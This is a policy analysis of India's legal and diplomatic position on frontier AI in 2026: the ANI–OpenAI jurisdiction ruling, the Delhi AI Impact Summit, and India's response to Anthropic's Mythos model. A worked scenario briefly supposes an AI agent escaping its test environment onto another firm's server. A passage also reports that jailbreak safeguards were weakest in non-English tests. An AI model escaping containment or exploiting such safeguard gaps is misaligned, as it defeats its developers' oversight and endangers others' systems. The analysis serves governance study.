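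Justice Amit Bansal rejected the objection for now on 24 July 2026. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), an analysis by the law firm AZB & Partners, reports that he found he could hear the suit because ANI has its main office in Delhi, and because OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to users in India and generated the disputed answers for them. He also held that Indian copyright law could apply to training on American servers, because the servers were only the "terminal step" in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone could escape Indian law by putting their servers in another country.

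The judge took this view provisionally, to decide whether to grant an interim injunction, and left for trial whether the Copyright Act governs every aspect of training overseas.

He then refused the injunction. He thought that training on freely available articles was probably fair dealing, a copyright exception that covers research. ANI could have blocked OpenAI's web crawlers but had not, and it had not shown that it had lost subscribers. It had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, which suggested that money could compensate for any damage. But stopping the training would hurt AI development in India and millions of ChatGPT users.

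ANI appealed, and on 15 September two judges told OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December (Mishra, 2026, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*). They declined to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side (Hindustan Times, *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*).

A court in Delhi has ruled that the location of a San Francisco company's servers doesn't settle the question of jurisdiction. If Parliament passed a law on dangerous models, the ruling would make it harder for a frontier developer with Indian users to argue that the law could not apply to it.

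The ruling doesn't supply that law, though. ANI's case began with Indian articles that belonged to an Indian company. A developer that uses American textbooks to train a model in virology has copied nothing from India, and no one in India has a right to sue over what the model learned. The judge's reasoning also doesn't suggest that courts would be quick to stop training. He gave great weight to the public benefits of AI even though the claimant had a property right. A judge might weigh a risk of mass death differently, but somebody would have to bring the case under some statute and produce evidence.

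Litigation is also slow. By the time the judge ruled, OpenAI had long since replaced the models he examined, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The suit may still have changed OpenAI's conduct for nearly two years without an injunction. According to Mint's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI’s reply on ANI plea to stop ChatGPT*, ANI's lawyer told the appeal judges that OpenAI had undertaken in September 2024 not to download content from ANI's website, and that this lasted until the July ruling. Giving up one website is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

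AZB & Partners add that the judge's broad view of "research" might influence how courts read a similar exemption in the data protection law. That could weaken one of the few Indian laws that apply during training.

### One dangerous model, from training to attack

Suppose an American company trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its testers discover that the model can break into a copy of a widely used banking system in an afternoon. Indian law did not require the company to run that test, and it does not require the company to report the result to India or fix the problem. CERT-In could ask for the results if it knew about the model, but the company would have a fair argument for not answering.

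The position changes slightly if the company rents its computing power in India. CERT-In requires data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's identity, location and reason for hiring the service, and to keep the record for at least five years after the customer leaves. India therefore already has a basic rule for identifying who uses large amounts of computing power. However, the provider doesn't have to assess the stated reason, and "training an AI model" would presumably be enough.

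Whether the Indian government is told that an American company has lost control of a model depends on where the affected server is. Suppose the company's engineers are using the model as an agent on their own network, and it gets out of its test environment and spends three hours on another firm's server. If that server is in Mumbai, the firm that owns it must report the intrusion to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, and CERT-In would expect a report from the American company too. The company probably has no obligations to India if the server is in Oregon.

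The company releases the model in May through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the company's computers. An Indian bank signs up, and so does a criminal gang under a false name. Several Indian laws now apply. CERT-In expects a contact person and logs, the RBI expects the bank to manage its supplier, and the consumer authority can investigate misleading advertisements. The government could also block the service, but none of these laws requires the company to disclose what its testers found in January, so officials have no particular reason to do so.

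In August, the gang uses the model to break into a second bank, which has never bought the model. The bank has six hours from noticing the break-in to report it to CERT-In. Indian law works fairly well at this point. CERT-In can order the developer to hand over its logs and cut off the gang, and 180 days of logs would go back to before the gang signed up. The police can charge the gang under the IT Act, with a maximum sentence of ten years if the bank's computers were a protected system. If the gang is found, the bank can seek compensation from it.

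The bank might also bring a claim against the developer, using the "assistance" argument under section 43. Prashant Mali, the Mumbai lawyer, told Free Press Journal that the law is still unclear about how to divide liability between developer, deployer, platform and user. MeitY's committee favoured a graded system, in which liability would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and how careful it had been. That system is still only a recommendation, but under it the January test result would be very damaging to the developer.

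Suppose instead that the company had published the model's weights in May. The gang downloads them and runs the model on computers it controls. It can retrain the model to remove any safeguards, and the developer has no account to close and no log of what the gang asked. CERT-In could ask the website hosting the weights for download records, and the government could block the site in India, but the gang already has its copy. If the gang rented computers from an Indian cloud provider, the provider's customer register might help police trace it. Indian law offers little else once the weights are public, so the absence of any duty before release is much more serious for these models than for one behind an API.

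### The legal force behind the December 2025 statement

The minister's sentence could mean only that existing laws still apply when someone uses AI. A bank that uses AI for lending must follow the RBI's rules, and a hospital that buys AI software must still follow medical law. In that sense nobody may deploy AI in India without restriction, but the same is true of ordinary products such as lifts and pressure cookers.

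If he meant that the government can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, the laws he named give him little support, because none of them contains a category of high-risk AI or requires a company to assess whether its model belongs in one. The Indian constitution lets the state restrict a citizen's trade only by law, so an Indian start-up that ignored the Guidelines could say that it had broken no law. A foreign developer can't invoke that right, but a prosecutor would still need to name the offence.

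Prasada also said that sector regulators would enforce the safeguards "within their legal mandate", but no regulator has a mandate over frontier models. If a developer released a frontier model to the public, the government could fall back on blocking under section 69A and on CERT-In's orders. Both powers existed long before the Guidelines, and officials can use them effectively only if they learn of the danger in some other way.

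### What a law like the European Union's would add

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models as well as their uses. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

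Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, examine the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, while CERT-In's maximum fine is about €100,000.

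The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The Act also has a gap at the stage where the invented agent escaped, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own use might therefore have very few obligations to the Commission.

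A similar Indian statute would change what happens in January in the worked example. The company would have to run the test, and it would have to report the results to an Indian authority if it planned to sell the model in India. The authority could ask about biology as well as hacking. It could delay the release or set conditions, and it would have a file to consult when deciding whether to block the service. A threshold based on computing power would probably exempt every Indian start-up for now, though it would need regular revision.

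For the statute to produce more than paperwork, India would also need people who can read the file and tell a thorough evaluation from a thin one. The EU gave this job to an office with technical staff, while the IndiaAI Safety Institute was still advertising for a director in May 2026.

Even a well-staffed authority would have little power over a developer that chose to stay out of India. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. If a developer did the same in India, the Indian authority would lose its claim to the test results, and Indian banks would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software. A gang in another country could still use the model against them. High fines make such a withdrawal more likely. For a company that earns 1% of its revenue in India, a single fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal three years of Indian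 revenue.

A developer could also keep serving Indian users and ignore the law. India could fine it, but collecting the money would be difficult unless the company had assets in the country. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments, for example, does not cover fines and penalties. India could also block the service, bar government departments and regulated companies from buying it, or prosecute local staff. Blocking the service or barring purchases would put pressure on the company but do some harm to Indian users, while prosecuting staff would mostly discourage developers from hiring in India. None of these measures would let India control model weights that had already been published.

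These limits are a reason for India to ask first for what developers can most easily provide. A company that sells in Europe already has to prepare evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports for the AI Office. An Indian law could require it to send the same documents to the Indian government before releasing a model in India, with protection for trade secrets. This would take little extra work, so the company would have less reason to refuse or leave India, and the government would learn of some dangers months before a bank had to report them. Whether India could ask for more, such as testing by its own experts or a delay to a launch, would depend on how much developers and their governments wanted from India.

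## February 2026: how the AI Impact Summit framed risk

In February 2026, many of the people India would have to persuade came to New Delhi for the five-day India AI Impact Summit. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and an official American delegation. The Indian government hosted the summit and chose its themes. It obtained promises from AI companies to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. It also won very broad support for a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier".

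### Three sutras and seven chakras

The summit, both a diplomatic meeting and a trade fair, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, reports about 600,000 attendees, 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors.

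The organisers chose People, Planet and Progress as the three guiding themes, which they called sutras. These are different from the seven sutras in the Guidelines, which MeitY presented again at the summit. Seven working groups, or chakras, prepared the results. Six dealt with skills, social inclusion, science, energy-efficient AI, access to AI resources, and economic growth, and the seventh was called "Safe and Trusted AI".

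According to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the official guide to the programme, the safety group's subject was "transparency, accountability, and shared safeguards for innovation". Its job was to strengthen governments' capacity and help countries learn from each other. In the same part of the guide, officials listed what India was doing for safe AI: the 13 research projects, the safety institute (which India "is establishing") and a proposal to make AI affordable for informal workers. The last is not a safety measure, so officials were using the category very loosely.

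The Indian organisers wanted to turn AI into "measurable outcomes across economies", whereas the British had called the Bletchley summit to make frontier AI safer. Their main reason was that computing power, data and infrastructure "remain unevenly distributed across countries and institutions", so many countries cannot build AI suited to their own needs. India presented as one answer its own subsidies, which let its researchers and start-ups rent computing power for less than Rs 100 an hour. The Press Information Bureau says this is under half the global rate.

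The guide's examples show whom the organisers had in mind. One is Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that answers farmers' questions about a government payment scheme in 11 regional languages and handles more than 20,000 queries a day. The service is very useful to farmers who cannot read a form, a group that participants at Bletchley had spent little time on.

Singh and colleagues add a political reason, writing that rules for AI can "entrench the existing concentration of technological capability" if the leading developers and their governments shape them alone. This is a reasonable worry. A government that can't afford many chips may suspect that rich countries are using a summit about restraining powerful models to stay ahead.

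### What the signatories agreed to

The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration with a section for each working group. The section for the "Safe and Trusted AI" group is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". According to Singh and colleagues, the group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of resources for testing and deploying AI. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project renamed. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the leaders' declaration at Seoul, six in the Paris statement and none in the Delhi declaration.

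The omission of "safety" looks deliberate. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States had turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Leaving the word out in Delhi may have made it easier for both countries to sign, though this is a guess.

The Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and the signatories do not address dangerous models in other terms either. They do not mention weapons, catastrophic damage or loss of control. They come closest when they say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". The second phrase most naturally means protecting AI systems from attackers. That might cover the theft of a model's weights, but not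 a model that helps a paying customer develop a pathogen.

The Delhi signatories did not return to the severe-risk thresholds that India and other governments had agreed in Seoul to work on. They also did not mention the International AI Safety Report 2026, the latest edition of a scientific review that came out of the Bletchley process.

Everything in the declaration is optional. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short text, and the signatories mostly "take note of" the new projects, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without promising to support it. GDN Online reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

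The declaration demanded little, which helps explain why Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a total of 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. An official list names 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agency for farming, for a total of 89. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries and the same two organisations. On any of these counts, the declaration had more signatories than any other in the summit series.

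### Why the Americans and the British signed

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement of February 2025. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. Britain did sign the Delhi declaration, although the declaration doesn't mention either subject and the same objection would seem to apply.

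The American position was more consistent. In Paris, the vice president had argued that governments should talk about AI's opportunities and that too much regulation could hold back innovation. The Delhi agenda suited that view much better than Bletchley's had. According to *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, rejected global governance of AI in his Delhi speech. The United States could sign the summit's declaration because it imposes no rules on AI.

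During the summit, the American and Indian governments announced a "U.S.-India AI Opportunity Partnership", which could affect a future Indian law. According to The Asia Group's summary, both sides pledged regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce its members' dependence on Chinese minerals and chips.

A pledge of this kind would not prevent the Indian Parliament from regulating frontier models, and requiring companies to send India test results they already have would hardly restrict growth. But a company that disliked the requirement could cite the pledge, and the American government could take up its complaint.

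### What the companies promised

On 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to the transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" and then read out four, but the last three were versions of the same one. He then called the companies' leaders onto the stage to join Modi.

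Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names 11 of them. Seven are foreign: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. None of the 11 is Chinese, although the Chinese government endorsed the declaration.

The first promise is to publish statistics by the next summit on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised data. Vaishnaw said this would help governments make policy on jobs and skills. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, adds that companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations.

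The second promise is to evaluate AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Kumar reports that the companies will work together on this and develop tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages. The Asia Group expects them to report their progress through existing schemes, such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which grew out of the G7's work on advanced AI.

In these accounts, no company promised to test for dangerous capabilities, set a risk threshold, delay a release or halt training. ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, says that the summit encouraged companies to invest in safety research. Speakers may have done so, but Vaishnaw did not list such investment among the commitments, and it isn't in the declaration.

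The usage statistics should be quite useful to a labour ministry, but they would barely help detect catastrophic misuse, because one person trying to grow a virus would not stand out in totals drawn from millions of people's requests.

The language promise could do more for safety than its wording suggests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. They are mostly interested in whether AI serves people who don't speak English. In July, however, an industry body connected the promise to weapons and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that tests for these dangers are mostly in English, while the people who might misuse a model speak many languages. (CBRN stands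 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, and described by the Frontier Model Forum, provides some evidence that this gap matters. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules were consistently the weakest of those tested, especially outside English. Human experts and an AI model both graded the answers, and some of their largest disagreements were in Telugu, a language of southern India. The governments of Britain, Japan, Kenya and several other countries took part, but the Forum's list of participants does not include India.

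This supports the case for the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test models in Indian languages, and a developer that has promised to work on the subject could hardly object that it is outside India's concern. The Forum calls national institutes "natural partners" for such tests. In its paper, however, the Forum advises on how to design the tests and does not report that any company has tested a model for biological risks in Hindi or Telugu. The Delhi promise would not oblige a company to do so, since a company could keep it by checking whether its chatbot explains crop insurance correctly in Marathi.

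### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies had promised much more about dangerous models than they did in Delhi. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original 16 include all seven foreign companies that The Asia Group names as signatories in Delhi.

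| Clause | Seoul, 2024 | Closest promise in New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Evaluate how well systems work in more languages and cultures |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and watch how close a model is to them | None |
| III | Explain how to keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights | None |
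| IV | Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold; if nothing can bring the risk down, do not develop or release it | None |
| V | Keep improving the methods for assessing and reducing risk | Develop tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages |
| VI | Assign staff, responsibility and resources within the company | None |
| VII | Tell the public how the company is carrying out the commitments, and give trusted bodies more detail | Publish usage statistics and report progress |
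| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks and checking compliance | None |

In the fourth and most important clause, companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Because the clause covers development as well as release, it could apply to a model that escapes its limits while still on the developer's own computers. No Indian law imposes such a restriction, and the Guidelines don't recommend one.

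The Seoul commitments are also weak. Each company defines its own thresholds, can change its approach later if it explains why, and can keep commercially sensitive details from the public. Under the commitments themselves, a company that ignored the fourth clause would risk only embarrassment.

The companies' Seoul promises on thresholds still stood after they made new ones in Delhi on language tests. The Indian government may have thought that Seoul had dealt with the matter. But the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and a year later there was something to examine. The host could have asked each chief executive whether the company's latest model had come near a threshold and who outside the company had checked. None of the accounts of the announcement mentions such a question.

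India also had a self-interested reason to revisit the Seoul commitments. In the second and seventh clauses, the companies agreed to consult their "home governments" on thresholds and share confidential details with them as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered. OpenAI's is the United States government, and the commitments give India no particular claim to the same information, regardless of how many Indians use ChatGPT.

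The organisers could have proposed that developers also share the details with the governments of their largest markets. The companies might have refused, or agreed to share only a summary. India had little to lose by asking, and even a summary of test results would have been more than MeitY or the safety institute could previously demand.

### Whether access counts as safety

The main criticism of the summit is that a series of meetings created to deal with dangerous AI no longer did so. Some people who worry about such AI still saw some value in the meeting. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, hoped binding agreements would follow.

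Defenders reply that the earlier summits defined what matters too narrowly. ISAS credits India with widening the agenda to include development and inclusion. Singh and colleagues argue that spreading AI to people who lack it is a proper basis for international cooperation and should not have to wait until governments settle safety questions. A stronger reply is that, for most of the world, access and present harms are themselves safety questions. A farmer is in danger today if a chatbot handles her language badly and tells her the wrong dose of pesticide. She would also be worse off if fear of AI kept a useful diagnostic tool out of the only clinic in her district.

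This is correct but incomplete. Poor performance in a neglected language can injure people, and the earlier summits gave it little attention. The organisers also recognised that AI can hurt people. Vaishnaw spoke about reducing risks and protecting human safety, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

But the Delhi declaration doesn't deal with present harms either. It covers the benefits of AI and how to spread them, but doesn't mention deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions or the exploitation of children, all of which MeitY's committee had discussed in the Guidelines three months earlier. This omission suggests that present harms were not the reason for moving on from Bletchley.

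People in poorer countries are also exposed to catastrophic risk. A virus made with a model's help would reach them too, and they would have fewer hospital beds and probably wait longer for a vaccine. An attack on widely used banking software could also hurt them more, because a small bank in a poor country is less likely to have engineers who can repair the damage overnight. These countries have good reason to want frontier models tested, but almost no say in whether that happens. A summit in the Global South was a good place to make this argument.

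The organisers could have addressed both subjects. The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a separate voluntary text about sharing AI resources, which 25 countries and international organisations endorsed, according to Singh and colleagues. The other governments only took note of it in the declaration. A few willing governments could have signed a short statement on frontier risk in the same way, leaving the rest free to stay out. In Seoul, leaders, ministers and companies had each signed different texts.

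The best defence of leaving out frontier risk is diplomatic. India wanted American participation and investment, and the American government disliked talk of global controls. Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements around the summit at more than $200 billion, and any statement on frontier risk would have addressed the American technology companies that announced projects in India, among others. A host in that position might well avoid the subject. But this was India's best opportunity to question frontier developers about that risk, and India used it to discuss other subjects.

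### What has followed

The clearest product so far is the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have worked. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courts, and lists the money and staff another country would need to copy it. Singh and colleagues recommend adding "failure stories" about projects that harmed users or were abandoned. This would make the collection much more useful for safety, because officials can currently learn very little from it about what can go wrong.

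The Trusted AI Commons is meant to share benchmarks and tools, so it would be a natural place for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the signatories did not say whether it should include any. Open access to some of these tests would also be a problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the questions in a weapons test can contain hazardous details.

At the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Asia Group describes the network's purpose as safety research and training suited to developing countries. The network could eventually supply the testers the Indian institute lacks, if it gets funding and access to models.

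The companies have until the next summit to publish their usage statistics, so none of them is late yet. OpenAI released data on Indian users in October 2026 that fits what the companies promised, though it may have done so for other reasons.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, planned regular calls from spring 2026 to help its partners prepare, according to its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026). The organisation wants to use the summit to promote its work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that systems behave as their makers claim. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) focuses instead on the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, which it argues will determine whether the Delhi principles become enforceable standards. That seems optimistic, because the signatories chose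 principles that are hard to enforce, and it is unclear what would count as breaking a promise to "take note".

More practically, Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss discuss an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to do it themselves. India would benefit because its officials could read the results of serious tests without first building a laboratory as good as Britain's.

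The institution would still depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Singh and colleagues see little support for a global watchdog with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, especially among the countries that lead in AI. The Swiss would probably have to start with companies that volunteer.

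## April to July 2026: Claude Mythos and India's bargaining power

Less than two months after the Delhi summit, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Indian banks and government departments depend on a lot of old software. For the first time, a frontier model's abilities became an urgent matter for Indian ministers, who told banks to strengthen their defences and asked for access to the model.

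### What the model could do

In a note on 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* (2026). Many were zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. News Arena India mentions bugs that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model could also write code to exploit the flaws it found.

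These are the company's own claims, but the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. The institute concluded that the model could "execute multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and discover and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously", as quoted in *Mythos challenge*, an April editorial in The Indian Express. In a multi-stage attack, an intruder gets into one computer, steals a password there, uses it to reach a second computer, and continues until they control the target. The institute tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

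The institute's conclusion was about vulnerable networks. It doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended bank, but many banks are not well defended.

Anthropic restricted access because the same skill helps attackers and defenders, and a public release would have let people with little expertise do an expert's work. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to between 40 and 50 organisations, mostly American, so that they could first find and fix flaws in their own systems. These included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic soon reported that someone had gained unauthorised access to the model.

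The arrangement also made most of the world wait for access. An American bank in the programme could repair its systems months before an Indian bank learned of the flaws in its own. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, calls this an "asymmetry in access" and recommends that India modernise or replace its old systems. That is good advice whatever Anthropic does, but the work takes years.

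### Banks and cyber defence

On 23 April, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the heads of Indian banks. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented and told the Indian Banks' Association to set up a coordinated way to respond, News On AIR (2026) reported. She also urged banks to take pre-emptive measures to protect their systems, customers' data and money, according to the finance ministry's account in Lokmat Times' *Sitharaman holds meeting with banks on emerging threats linked to AI models*. Days later she called Mythos "a new threat which is as big as a threat of war", Kumar (2026) reports in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

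The RBI was calmer. Its officials attended the April meeting, and a finance ministry official told reporters that the ministry and the RBI were studying how much risk the financial sector faced. By late May, the RBI had held several rounds of meetings with banks to explain the threat, according to officials quoted by Roy, Bhatia and Sen in *Mythos threat*. The RBI said publicly that it was prepared for cyber threats from Mythos, according to a headline in Free Press Journal. A central bank has good reason to reassure the public, because panic among depositors can do more damage than a cyberattack. But the RBI's claim is hard to assess without knowing which tests, if any, it was based on.

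CERT-In followed on 26 April with an advisory that it rated "high severity". The agency warned that frontier models could find flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). It told organisations to prepare for several attacks at once, monitor their systems in real time and decide beforehand who would deal with regulators. It also told small businesses to install security updates promptly and individuals to beware of AI-written phishing messages.

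Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a law firm's note on the advisory, points out that the advisory lacks the legal force of CERT-In's 2022 directions. The firm adds that CERT-In has previously asked organisations to show that they had followed relevant advisories, so ignoring this one would be risky. The note also mentions that SEBI had formed a task force on AI-related threats.

A month later, CERT-In published much fuller advice in its 38-page *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). CERT-In recognises that AI could let even untrained attackers "launch sophisticated cyber-attacks at scale", and that flaws are being exploited sooner after they are discovered. It therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. For example, a bank should divide its network so that an intruder in the marketing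 department can't reach the payment system.

India responded quickly and fairly competently. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, ministers had met the banks and CERT-In had issued an advisory. But they addressed those who might be attacked, and neither the advisory nor the blueprint contained instructions for Anthropic.

### The request for access

By the end of April, Indian officials were negotiating with the American government and with Anthropic at its headquarters, according to Kumar. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, had asked to join Project Glasswing. The government wanted access to be fair, without favouring some companies over others, Outlook Business reports. It was also considering a wider policy for similar models from other developers.

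According to Roy and colleagues, Anthropic told Indian officials that the American government would decide whether and when to share Mythos with any company or country. India's foreign ministry therefore led the talks with Washington. India wanted the model in a secure setup, preferably on Indian soil, and had already identified a facility and chosen experts to test the model.

Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which runs India's passport system, were meanwhile testing their software with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable Anthropic model that anyone could buy. Infosys was looking for flaws in Finacle, its banking software, which banks around the world use. CERT-In was testing the national biometric identity system, Aadhaar, and government login systems.

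In early June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations. Free Press Journal reported on 8 June that fewer than ten were Indian, some public and some private, but neither Anthropic nor the organisations said which. CERT-In was then only a contender to join. On 12 June, the American government changed the terms for all participants.

### Washington cuts off the supply

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, newer models built on the same technology. Fable was meant for the general public, while Mythos had fewer restrictions for specialised work. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including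 Americans.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of people using AI. Such controls could have been a serious problem for an American bank with engineers in Bengaluru.

On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that these partners were all American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls completely on 30 June.

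The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listing what Anthropic had agreed to do in return. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the US government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and tell the government about any malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's news report *Anthropic Export Controls*.

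The American government obtained commitments on future releases and on reporting misuse within 18 days because it had the legal power to stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers. India would have liked both commitments. OpenAI received no such order, but it also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, presumably because it knew it might receive one if it refused.

The order was a warning to India about dependence. A decision in Washington had cut off access to a product overnight, and the Indian government had no part in that decision or in the terms for restoring access.

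### What "60 to 70%" means

While India waited for access to Mythos, staff at CERT-In were using other models to search software for flaws, the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said on 13 July. He described the setup as a "sandbox or a 'war room'" (a sandbox is an isolated environment for testing). CERT-In believed these models to be about 60 to 70% as capable as Mythos, he said, according to Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too*. He called the exercise a dry run for Mythos's arrival.

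The basis of that figure is unclear, because Krishnan attributed it to CERT-In's belief and cited no test. At an industry conference on 3 July, he had said that existing models could do around 60 to 70% of the cybersecurity testing exercise, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). He was using the same numbers to describe how much of the job is possible without Mythos, which is different from how capable the substitutes are. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a news agency's account of his 13 July remarks, called the figure an estimate of the models' capabilities without mentioning that it was only CERT-In's belief.

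CERT-In also didn't have Mythos at the time, so it couldn't have run the models side by side. It may have compared published benchmark scores or made an informed guess.

Even with good data, a single percentage comparing a substitute with Mythos could mean many things. As an invented example, suppose an attack has five steps, and Mythos completes each step 98% of the time while the substitute completes each step 90% of the time. The substitute is about 92% as good at a single step. But Mythos would complete the whole attack 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and the substitute 59% (0.90⁵), making the substitute only about 65% as good overall. An official could honestly report either 92% or 65% for the same pair of models.

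The missing part also matters more than its size suggests. If weaker models find 65 of the 100 flaws in a payment system, the other 35 are probably the hardest to find, but an attacker with a model like Mythos needs only one of them. The dry run was still worth doing, because repairing the 65 flaws would leave attackers fewer ways in, and most attackers don't have Mythos either.

By November, the estimate for the substitutes had risen to 80 to 85%, according to Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos*, a Hindi news report that draws on the business site Moneycontrol. The report describes no test behind this figure either. CERT-In could now measure it by running Mythos and the substitutes on the same code and counting what each finds. Publishing the results would provide more evidence about a frontier model than the IndiaAI Safety Institute has produced so far.

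### Access for one agency, in November

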